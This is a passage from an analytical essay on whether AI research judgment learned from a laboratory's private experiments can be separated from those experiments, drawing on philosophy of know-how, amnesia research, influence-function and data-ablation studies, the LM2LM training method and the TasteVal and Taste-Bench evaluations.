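If Ryle is right, no list of facts amounts to the skill. A thief who stole the list would be like the stupid chess player. Ryle did think that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, as Mrs Beeton did for cooks, but that such principles come after the practice and mainly help learners. So a laboratory could write down its researchers' principles, but hiding the document wouldn't take away anyone's skill.

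If Stanley and Williamson are right, someone could in principle list the facts that make up a skill, and the laboratory could withhold them one by one. But withholding a fact would also withhold the part of the skill that consists of it. This is the constitutive reading of "cannot be separated". Intellectualism therefore makes secrets easier to define, but it doesn't make it easier to have the skill without them.

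The list might also be impossible to write in useful words. Stanley and Krakauer describe a punch-drunk boxer who is expert at fighting left-handers but can't explain how, except by swinging his fists and saying, "This is how you fight a southpaw." They count this as knowledge of a fact. On their view, then, a skill could consist partly of facts that its holder can only demonstrate, so a security officer might struggle to write them down.

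So the philosophical dispute matters less to a laboratory than it first appears to. A laboratory needs to know whether a skill comes in pieces that someone can find and remove one at a time. Intellectualism makes this easy to imagine, since facts are separate items. Ryle's view allows it too, because a cook can lose the knack of making pastry and still make good soup. Only evidence about how particular skills work can show whether they are separable in this way.

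### A star in a mirror

The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes to control his epilepsy. Afterwards he forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened, although his intelligence was unharmed.

*The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes a test that the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962. H.M. had to trace the outline of a five-pointed star with a pencil while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. He learned to do this over ten trials and retained the skill very well across three days, but by the end he had no memory of having done the task before.

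Milner later recalled, in a lecture summary published by the American science association AAAS (2013), that H.M. had learned "at a normal rate", but her original report gave no results from healthy people for comparison. Later studies of other movement tasks did compare him with healthy people, and he started out worse than they did but still improved from day to day.

Mirror drawing is partly a bodily skill, the kind Collins calls somatic, which AI research hardly uses. Cohen and Squire (1980) tested a more intellectual skill. They asked eight amnesic patients to read groups of words in mirror writing on three days, and again about three months later. The patients, who had lost their memory through injury, alcohol-related brain disease or electroconvulsive therapy, learned to do this as quickly as matched controls and still had the skill at the last session. But they gained less than the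 controls did when the same words were repeated. Cohen and Squire borrowed Ryle's terms and concluded that knowing how and knowing that are distinct in the nervous system itself.

De Brigard (2019), in *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems*, describes a study of a skill closer to research taste, in which people tried to learn to predict the weather from cues that were only sometimes right. Amnesic patients learned to do it but did badly on a memory test. Patients with Parkinson's disease never mastered the predictions but did as well as healthy people on the memory test. Because each group did better on a different task, the result can't be explained by one task being easier.

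De Brigard still thinks the two kinds of memory are much less cleanly divided than textbooks suggest. H.M. did learn some new facts. In one test he had to say which of two names belonged to a famous person, and he got 88% right for people who became famous after his operation, compared with 92% for those famous before it. He could also say precisely why 12 of the newer celebrities were famous.

Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. In a later study, amnesic patients learning to use unfamiliar tools also improved only when someone explained the tools again each day. So the experimenters were supplying facts that the patients couldn't keep. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* adds a puzzle. The adjustments people make without noticing tend to make mirror tasks harder, so it is unclear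 what H.M. used to learn the task.

The amnesia studies establish that people can improve through practice they don't remember. But a person can forget a training session and still know what it taught. Similarly, a model might be unable to recall any of the experimental records it trained on and still hold their lesson in a form that someone could state.

### How a rule becomes a habit

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson proposed how people turn facts into skill. In his theory, the mind stores facts separately from rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". Beginners have only general rules for finding a relevant fact and working out what to do about it. Practice turns these into specialised rules, a process Anderson called knowledge compilation.

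Suppose a new researcher has read the memo from the 40-run example. A colleague proposes easy-to-hard ordering for a model with 15 billion weights. At first, the researcher needs three rules to answer:

1. If I have to judge a proposal, recall what I know about the change. (She recalls the memo.)
2. If the finding depends on the size of the model, compare sizes. (15 billion is far above the point where the effect reverses.)
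3. If the model is on the wrong side of that point, advise against the change.

Compilation has two parts. Composition merges rules that regularly follow one another, so the three become one. Proceduralization then writes the remembered fact into the rule, so that she no longer has to look it up. After she has judged enough proposals, she is left with this:

*If a proposal orders the data from easy to hard, and the model has at least 3 billion weights, advise against it.*

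This rule works without the memo. Since the researcher no longer uses the memo, she may forget it and still give the same advice. If someone asks her why, she may say only that the idea doesn't feel right for a model that big. Anderson's own example was a telephone number that a person can still dial but no longer recite.

In this theory, deleting a fact after enough practice doesn't remove its content, because the rule has its own copy. Anyone who could read the rule could rewrite most of the memo. But the theory also treats compiled rules as separate items, so a person could in principle lose this one and keep the others. Premise 3 would then be false for skills of this kind, if someone had a way to find and remove the rule.

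Anderson's account begins with a stated fact, but the ranker in the 40-run example was never given the memo. In later versions of the theory, people can also build rules from worked examples, which are closer to the comparisons the ranker learned from.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984) studied people who learned a task from practice, in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In one of their tasks, volunteers ran a simulated sugar factory. They repeatedly chose how many workers to employ, and tried to bring output to a target and hold it there. A program worked out the result from a formula:

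$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + e$$

Here $P_t$ is the new output in thousands of tons, $P_{t-1}$ is the previous output, $W_t$ is the number of workers in hundreds, and $e$ is a random error of −1, 0 or 1. The formula makes the factory hard to understand because the same number of workers can produce very different amounts. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and output is 6,000. A manager who hires 900 workers and keeps them will see output jump to about 12,000 tons, fall back to about 6,000 and keep swinging.

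With practice, people became better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

This suggests that a skill can grow without any facts, and that people can learn facts without gaining any skill. Shanks and St John (1994) disputed such conclusions in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems*, a review of research on unconscious learning. They argued that a test of what people know must cover the information they actually used and be sensitive enough to detect everything they are aware of.

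A questionnaire about how the factory works can easily fail this standard, because a player doesn't need the formula. She may just remember that the last time output was 6,000 tons, hiring 800 workers brought it close to the target. She couldn't state the general principle, but she could answer a question about that particular situation. Shanks and St John concluded that nobody had convincingly shown unconscious learning in any of the areas they reviewed. They argued that people often fail to report a rule because they have learned a collection of cases or fragments.

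In a later study with the same kind of task, the psychologist William Stanley and colleagues (1989) asked players to explain to someone else how to control the system. The players improved well before they could give useful advice, but with more practice some could give it. This suggests that at least some of the knowledge behind the skill could be put into words.

### What carries over to a network

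H.M. could learn mirror drawing because the surgeon had left the necessary parts of his brain in place. The inner temporal lobe is important for forming memories of facts and events, while skills and habits depend on other structures, including the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. An injury can therefore damage one kind of memory and largely spare the other. Anderson's theory also assumes two separate stores.

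A typical language model has no built-in division between facts and skills. The same training procedure adjusts the same weights whether a text states a fact or demonstrates a skill. Facts and skills may still end up in different parts of the network, but only experiments on networks can show whether they do. The human studies show that a brain can hold skills separately from facts, so nothing about skill itself rules out that separation.

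Premise 3 also concerns a different operation from H.M.'s. His surgery mainly stopped him from forming new memories, whereas a laboratory would want to remove facts from a model that already had the skill. The amnesic patient L.S.J. is a closer match. Before she lost her memory, she was skilled in art, music, flying and driving. *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* (Neuroscience News) reports that she lost a great deal of general knowledge, including which artists had made famous works, but kept facts connected with her four skills. This is what one would expect if premise 3 is right, since the facts a skill uses would be the hardest to remove without harming it. But L.S.J. is a single patient, and her brain damage wasn't an attempt to remove those facts.

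Shanks and St John's standard for tests applies more directly to networks, because it doesn't depend on how brains work. If a laboratory asked the ranker to state what it had learned about easy-to-hard ordering, got a useless answer and concluded that it had learned nothing, the laboratory would be repeating the mistake made with the factory questionnaire. A fairer test would have the ranker rank the same change at several model sizes, which is also how an outsider could extract the lesson.

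## How training turns experiments into judgment

Premise 2 is that training a model on a laboratory's experiments builds judgment into the weights. Most research on what models learn from training examples covers arithmetic, grammar and general knowledge, where answers are easy to check. The most direct evidence about research judgment dates from October 2026, when a team trained a model to propose improvements to other language models.

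### Estimating what one document did

To find out what a document contributed to a model, researchers could train the model again without it and compare the two versions. With millions of documents, nobody can afford that. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. For a training document $x$ and one of the model's answers, the estimate is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

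The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $L(x)$ is the model's loss on the document, a number that is high when the model finds the text improbable. $\nabla L(x)$ lists how fast the loss changes as each weight rises, and so shows which way the document pushes the weights.
- $H$ describes how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves upwards as the weights move. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the weights in place, and multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks the push.
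- $\nabla f$ lists how fast the logarithm of the answer's probability changes as each weight rises.

The product estimates how much more probable the answer would become if the document counted for a little more in training.

In a model with a single weight, each of these is one number. Suppose raising the weight lowers the loss on the document ($\nabla L = -2$) and makes the answer more probable ($\nabla f = 3$), and $H = 6$. The influence is then $-3 \times \frac{1}{6} \times (-2) = 1$, so the document supports the answer. If the other documents constrained the weight ten times as strongly ($H = 60$), the influence would be only 0.1.

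For a large model, $H$ would be a table with billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to its minimum, which rarely happens. An influence score is therefore an estimate, and only retraining can confirm it.

### Mount Everest and the slope of a line

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two models from the AI company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 35 billion. A typical factual question was which mountain is the tallest in the world. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics: arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and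 equations with one unknown.

Scoring all the training data for one question would take about as much computing as training the model did. The researchers therefore scored a sample of 5 million documents, each a few hundred words long, and searched the 500 most influential ones for the answer.

| Questions | Answer found, 7-billion model | Answer found, 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
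| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained a step of the solution but hadn't ranked in the top 500. The documents that did rank highly tended to show how to do that kind of calculation. With the smaller model, the top 100 included a formula or code for finding a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions, and with the larger model it did for all 20. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions had no such overlap.

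So a model can learn something from a worked calculation that it then uses on new numbers. Premise 2 requires that the record of one experiment similarly improve a model's judgment about another. That is a large extrapolation from slopes, though, because the rule for finding a slope fits on one line and always works.

The sample is a further weakness. The documents that mattered most for reasoning could have been rare ones that it missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the documents they did find were so plainly relevant. They also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and they never retrained their models without the influential documents. (On a smaller scale they did something similar. When they removed influential examples from a short additional round of training, accuracy fell further than when they removed random ones.)

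### Taking the evidence away

Several teams have since done the retraining, though only with models a small fraction of that size. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

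On average they did, but much less reliably for facts than for some of the grammar. With a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its halves, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned just one. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that the Wikipedia text supported. This makes the contrast Ruis and colleagues drew less clear, because a model's knowledge of a fact may also depend on many sentences that don't state it.

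Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They measured whether two training examples push a model's weights in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same and 0 means unrelated. Examples from different tasks scored about 0.4 if their answers had the same format, such as a choice between A, B, C and D. Examples with the same questions scored about 0 if they called for different kinds of answer. Worked solutions to slope problems look alike, so the influence they share may come partly from their layout.

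Ruis and colleagues had anticipated this and tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. The overlap mostly disappeared, though they thought some of it came from the formatting of the steps. Kim and colleagues studied examples from a later stage of training and accept that the influence of the original training documents is a separate matter.

Removing whole kinds of evidence gives clearer results. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 152 million weights from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic in four formats. They tested it on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training data. They then continued training several times from the point where the skill was just emerging, each time leaving out one kind of material.

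| Material left out | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Programs that do the calculation | 139 |
| Solutions written out in words | 144 |

The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so the model's zero without them may reflect lost practice in giving answers in the required form as well as in the arithmetic. The experiment still shows that a model can depend heavily on demonstrations for a skill and much less on the separate facts involved.

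Lee and colleagues also scored individual blocks of text. The blocks that mattered most differed between training runs, even when the runs used the same blocks, but the kinds of text that mattered stayed the same. If this holds for experimental records, a laboratory can't expect to find the few records that gave a model its judgment, because training the model again might make it depend on different ones.

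The result most relevant to secrecy comes from a study of grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns, one of which makes "most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "noticed herself" wrong. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that their rules identified as an example of it. From the remaining sentences, they removed the 60,000 that most influenced how well the model learned the pattern, about 2.5% of the text, and trained the model again. For all 15 patterns in each of five models, accuracy fell more than when they removed similar sentences at random. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

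The models had therefore learned each rule partly from sentences that contain no example of it. A laboratory that keeps every statement of a secret out of the training data might still leave in much text from which a model could learn the same thing. But removing the evidence for one pattern barely affected the others (a median loss of 0.3 points, against 11.4 for the pattern itself). At least in grammar, then, a developer can remove the evidence for one skill before training and leave the others nearly intact.

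### A model that proposes experiments

None of these studies involved research judgment. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, tested it directly. The team, from Amazon and several universities, calls its method LM2LM. Each task specifies a small language model, the amount of training it gets and a standard recipe for training it. The job is to propose a change to the recipe. The builder, a second language model, turns the proposal into code and runs it, and the gain is the standard recipe's loss minus the new one:

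$$g = b - \ell$$

For most of the models in the study, the loss is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text. On one task, the standard recipe finishes at 1.3750 bits. A change that lowers this to 1.3580 has a gain of 0.0170 bits per byte.

Lin and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning to improve the proposer, their name for the model that writes the proposals. Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It requires a great many scores, and the team calculated that running 25,600 proposals, at 45 hours of processor time each, would cost more than $16 million.

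They therefore used a research world model, a language model that predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. The term comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which reports that such predictions improve when the prompt contains records of past experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that prediction is so useful in research because someone who can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* had already suggested using a predictor to train models that generate ideas, and *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a similar method that made training three to four times faster.

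In LM2LM the proposer is Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and it is the only one whose weights change. The research world model is OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. It starts with 100 experimental records in its prompt, all from real runs. One round of training goes like this:

1. The proposer receives a task and a short history of up to eight earlier experiments on it. It writes eight proposals.
2. The research world model predicts the gain of each proposal.
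3. Software turns each prediction into a reward. It divides the gain by a typical size for that task, so that tasks with large gains don't dominate, and limits extreme values. Unusual kinds of change earn a small bonus, while repeated or unworkable proposals lose out.
4. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the proposal's advantage.
5. Training adjusts the proposer's weights so that proposals with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

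Suppose a group has four proposals, with rewards of 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6. The average is 0.2, so the advantages are 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. Training strongly favours the first proposal, slightly favours the second and discourages the other two. If the research world model had overestimated every reward by 0.5, the average would also have been 0.5 higher and the advantages would have been the same. Errors in the overall level of the predicted gains therefore do no harm, as long as the differences between proposals are correct.

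That gets harder as training goes on, because the proposer drifts towards whatever the research world model overrates, including changes that no record covers. To correct this, the team calibrated the predictions at three points during the 96 training steps. Each time, the builder ran 31 to 38 of the highest-rated proposals, and the team added the measured results to the research world model's prompt. This brought the total to 200 real runs.

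The team extended training to 128 steps to compare LM2LM with a version that never went beyond the first 100 records. In that version, the research world model ranked two proposals correctly 72% of the time at first but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. With calibration, the final figure was 61%.

The proposer was never trained to reproduce the records. Apart from the short histories in its prompts, it received information about the experiments only through thousands of small rewards and penalties. In this respect it resembles the ranker in the 40-run example.

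### How much better it got

The team tested the proposers on tasks that the training had left out, and actually ran every proposal. There were 60 test situations with ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and 18 with diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in. The table gives the average gain over four proposals per situation, in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. (A nat is a unit of information like the bit, and a token is a word or part of one.)

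| Proposer | Ordinary models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | −7.94 | −4.18 |
| Qwen with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 4.03 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 1.98 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 4.94 |
| Qwen trained to imitate the 300 recorded proposals | −12.19 | −3.09 |
| Qwen trained to imitate the 114 that had worked | −22.95 | −3.72 |
| Qwen trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 7.10 |

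Every proposer received the same short history in each test situation, so the difference between Qwen before and after training comes from its weights. The experiments, the predictions and the reinforcement learning together cost about $56,000, which is little for an AI company.

The improvement was uneven. Much of the trained proposer's average for ordinary models comes from Qwen3, a family of related designs. Without Qwen3, the average drops to 4.42, though no other proposer exceeds 3.09. On another family, NanoChat, GPT-6-sol with the 300 records did better than the trained proposer in all 17 situations. For ordinary models, 39% of the trained proposer's suggestions still made the result worse.

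Plain imitation of the same records failed badly. Most of the 300 proposals had not improved on the standard recipe, so a model trained to imitate them was copying mostly failures. Keeping only the 114 successes left very few examples, and a change that worked on one task may do harm on another. Another possible reason comes from *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025), where models trained by imitation relied more on remembered answers than models trained by reinforcement learning did.

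But imitation can be the right kind of training. Mule and colleagues used an equally simple method to train a model on 10,619 comparisons, and it learned to pick the better of two ideas well. The models trained by imitation in the LM2LM study, by contrast, learned to output the proposal regardless of its result. A laboratory would probably find it easier to train a model to judge proposals well than to write good ones.

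In a separate test, the team removed every Qwen3 record from the proposer's training and from the research world model's prompt. On 12 Qwen3 situations, this proposer's average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6-sol with in-context records and 3.53 for Qwen before training. The version trained with Qwen3 records averaged 67.58 on the same situations, so most of the gain didn't depend on Qwen3 results.

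This is good evidence that the proposer had learned more than a list of what worked where. But the new family was partly familiar. Its models share their training text and tests with two other families in the study. Qwen3 is also an earlier public design from the company that made the proposer, so the proposer may already have been trained on text about it. And the proposer beat GPT-6-sol with records in only 62.5% of the situations (counting ties as half), so a few large wins account for much of its lead.

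### What went into the weights

At least one thing the proposer learned looks a lot like the lesson of the 40 runs. The research world model rewarded one type of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) highly on the OLMo-3 and Qwen3 families and penalized it on NanoChat. As the proposer trained, the share of its OLMo-3 proposals that used this optimizer rose from 7% to 78%, while the share on NanoChat fell to zero. Real runs confirmed both choices. The optimizer improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it and did considerable harm on NanoChat. Like the lesson of the 40 runs, this one can be stated in one sentence, so it gives little support to premise 1.

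The source of this judgment is less clear. GPT-6-sol has a lot of general knowledge about machine learning even without the records, and its predictions supplied nearly all the rewards. The team didn't train a proposer using a research world model without any records. Some of what the proposer learned may therefore be GPT-6-sol's general knowledge, passed on by something close to distillation. This is possible even though the proposer came to beat GPT-6-sol, because recognising a good idea is often easier than thinking of one.

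The experiments did matter, however. In one comparison, the team again calibrated with 200 real runs, but picked the proposals at random instead of taking the most highly rated. The average gain on ordinary models fell from 17.06 to 10.84. One of the randomly chosen runs replaced part of a model's attention mechanism and happened to improve the result on its task by 1.43%. With that record in its prompt, the research world model began to reward the change. By the end of training, the change made up 53% of the proposals on held-out OLMo-3 tasks, where it made results worse on average.

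The two versions differed in other records too, so that single run may not fully explain why their proposals differed. But the case shows how an experiment can shape a model that was never trained to reproduce it, and how a lucky result can lead to a bad habit. This is fairly strong support for the causal part of premise 2, because a different choice of experiments produced a model that made different proposals.

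The judgment may also depend on what the model knew beforehand. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a study that controlled everything a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning built usable procedures from pieces the model could previously use only weakly. If LM2LM works the same way, the proposer's skill comes partly from a laboratory's results and partly from general knowledge that any laboratory's model would have, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

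Three other matters remain open. The test prompts always contained a short history of experiments, so the proposer may partly have learned to use such histories better, a general skill that need not involve storing anyone's results. The experiments also weren't secret, since they used public model designs and mostly varied familiar settings, such as how quickly the learning rate falls. Nobody tried to recover the experimental records from the trained proposer, so the study can't show how much of those records its weights still hold.

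### Experiments nobody ran

A model may learn a great deal from a laboratory's records without learning good judgment, because the records contain results only for the experiments the laboratory chose to run. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a name from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives an example from a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. When the system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. But it had no repayment records for loans its officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the system would have been right to approve them.

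Air Street Press' *AI needs science’s search history* applies the problem to laboratories. A laboratory that considers five experiments and runs one doesn't learn how the other four would have turned out. A model trained on its decisions can learn to imitate the laboratory's taste, but the records can't show that the taste was good. The model may also learn general lessons from local circumstances. If a laboratory never used cryo-electron microscopy because it didn't own the microscope, a model may learn that the technique is rarely worth trying.

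Suppose an AI laboratory considered 100 experiments and ran 20, of which 10 succeeded. A model trained on its records picks its own 20 from the same 100. The laboratory ran 8 of these, and 6 succeeded. The other 12 were never run, so the model's success rate could be anywhere from 30% (6 of 20) to 90% (18 of 20). The records therefore can't show whether the model's picks are better or worse than the laboratory's, which succeeded 50% of the time.

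A model can also learn something false from this gap. Many laboratories try an idea on a small model first and move to a large one only if it works. Some ideas do nothing for small models but help large ones, the reverse of easy-to-hard ordering. The records would contain these ideas only as failures, and a ranker trained on those records might place them near the bottom at every size. The laboratory would then follow that ranking, leave the ideas untested on large models and never discover the mistake.

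Using a different measure of success doesn't necessarily help. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to judge which of two research ideas had drawn more citations, then used its judgments to reward a second model for proposing ideas. But only published papers get cited, and citation counts depend on what other researchers already find interesting. A model trained this way may learn to predict a field's preferences without getting better at predicting how experiments will turn out.

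LM2LM avoids much of the problem because its researchers could run any experiment they wanted. They chose their starting experiments to cover many kinds of change, and they ran every proposal in the final test, so the measured gains don't depend on anyone's earlier choices. Calibration also filled gaps in the records as they became important. For example, one change to the NanoChat recipe altered how much text the model processes between weight updates. None of the first 100 records covered it, and the research world model wrongly predicted that it would help. Without calibration, the share of NanoChat proposals that used the change rose from about 30% to 79%. With calibration, the builder ran seven such proposals, five of which did worse than the standard recipe, and the share fell to 8%.

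A laboratory that trains a model on its old logs has no such correction. Air Street Press suggests that laboratories write down the options they considered before they know the results, and sometimes pay to run the second choice. It also proposes giving one model only published papers and another model papers plus a laboratory's decision history, then seeing which chooses better experiments on unfamiliar projects elsewhere. If the history helps only inside the laboratory that produced it, the model has memorized how that laboratory works rather than learned a general skill.

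The objection is therefore a reason to expect worse judgment from the model, but it doesn't show that the records left nothing in the weights. Bad habits are also private, and a model can learn them as easily as sound lessons. They do make the dilemma in premise 3 less severe, because removing a bad habit from the model would not make it less competent.

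## Whether good judgment needs one lab's experiments

A laboratory's records can shape a model's judgment, but the model may not need them to judge well. An experienced researcher who changes employers is useful before reading any of the new employer's internal documents. If research competence is as general in models as it is in people, a laboratory could leave its secret experiments out of the training data and still get a competent research model. This would avoid the dilemma in premise 3, because the weights would hold no secrets to remove.

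### Models against 24 experts

The best evidence for this objection is TasteVal, a test of research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing a language model's training text or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and keep them private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

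They did release one task that they had decided not to use. The participant gets a pool of about 5 billion tokens of uncleaned web text in nine languages and picks 500 million to train a small model on. Every language counts equally in the score, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The participant has to decide how strictly to filter the text, how often to repeat the scarce languages and how to order the training data.

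People and models only propose experiments and interpret the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 does the coding in every trial. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor built for AI work, and must finish within 120 hours of real time.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Twenty models tried the tasks, usually six times each.

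The main result is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

$s$ is the lower of the two final scores. $C$ is the computing time at which the stronger run first reached $s$, or the full 40 hours for the weaker run. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0, and the model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The multiplier is then 40/20 = 2. If the model had instead ended at 0.6, a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

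Jaffe and Sherburn combine the runs with a geometric mean, so that multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. Comparing models directly with the experts can't distinguish between models far below them or between models far above them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in age, and convert the result to the experts' scale.

| Participant | Developer | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
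|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The last column shows how good the final result was, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

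Opus 5.5 therefore needed less than half the experts' computing time to match them, but its final lead over the naive solution was only 14% larger than theirs. Opus 5.5's interval is wide because multipliers vary greatly between tasks. The 2.30 excludes the task Opus 5.5 refused, and scoring everyone on the other seven gives the 2.25 mentioned earlier. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

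The tasks suit models partly because each has a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The models also didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving.

The models did well without any new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 final submissions with the research literature, and it found no new component in any of them. The more efficient runs mostly combined published techniques. If choosing well among public methods is enough to beat the experts, secret methods aren't essential.

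### Where the winner's taste came from

However, Anthropic doesn't publish the training data for its model Opus 5.5. Keeping TasteVal's tasks secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but Opus 5.5 may still have learned from private experiments on similar problems, since frontier laboratories work on every topic that TasteVal is known to cover.

Such an experiment could help in the released task, where the participant chooses the order of the training documents for a model with about 34 million weights. A participant trained on the 40 runs would favour easy-to-hard ordering, because those runs showed that it helps small models. Sorting training data by difficulty is an old idea, so the submission would count as a use of published techniques, and only the knowledge of when sorting works would be secret.

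The experts aren't a comparison group free of secrets either, because several had worked at frontier laboratories and presumably used whatever judgment they had developed there.

Two of the results do favour the objection. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points models gain on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that laboratories may not yet be training for taste directly, so it may be improving as a by-product. Models from two rival companies also scored above the best experts on average, so neither company's secrets are likely to be indispensable.

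However, more capable models also tend to come later, from laboratories that have run more private experiments, so the correlation doesn't show whether capability or those experiments matter. The companies may also hold many of the same secrets, since researchers move between them. Settling the question would require training two versions of a model, one with a laboratory's private records and one without, and testing both, but TasteVal includes no such pair.

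### Choosing before the result is in

Results from another test that autumn seem less flattering. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Taste-Bench, 502 questions taken from records of AI agents at work. Each question shows the record up to a fork, where the agent could go either way, and hides what happened next. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task that went different ways, and others from a single attempt in which the agent abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. The known outcome determines the right answer.

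In one research question, the task is to repair a language model after someone has corrupted the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary. The agent can either retrain only that table or rescale it by various factors and keep the best version. Retraining lowered the model's loss to 7.38, while the best rescaling reached only 10.15.

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Pan and colleagues asked every question in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25% on average. On the 112 research questions, 14 models averaged 50.9% for forks between two attempts and 50.8% for forks within one attempt.

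But that baseline makes the models look better than they are, because a model with consistent but worthless preferences would score about 50%. A fairer measure is the average over the two orders, where either kind of guessing gives 50%. By that measure, the models have some judgment, but not much. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 65.2% on engineering and research questions together. The 14 models averaged about 56%, even though one of them failed to give a readable answer almost half the time.

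These results don't contradict TasteVal. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per TasteVal run and could learn from each result, whereas a model taking Taste-Bench chooses once and sees no result. A poor first guess does little harm if the next experiment corrects it. Pan and colleagues also removed questions that were easy to answer from the wording alone, tested no model as recent as Opus 5.5 and reported no human score. Their figures therefore don't show how often models choose badly in ordinary research, or whether people would choose better.

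Taste-Bench is more informative about where general competence is not enough. Pan and colleagues had a model judge how much an observer would need to see before the right choice became clear. When a decisive fact was already visible, the 14 models averaged 62.3%. When the answer depended on at least one further completed test, they averaged 21.0%, and giving two of the models more time to reason made no clear difference. Questions of the second kind made up 33 of the 112 research questions but only 36 of the 390 engineering questions.

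A lab's records should help most in these cases, because the lab may already have run the test. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone the model size at which ordering training examples from easy to hard stops helping.

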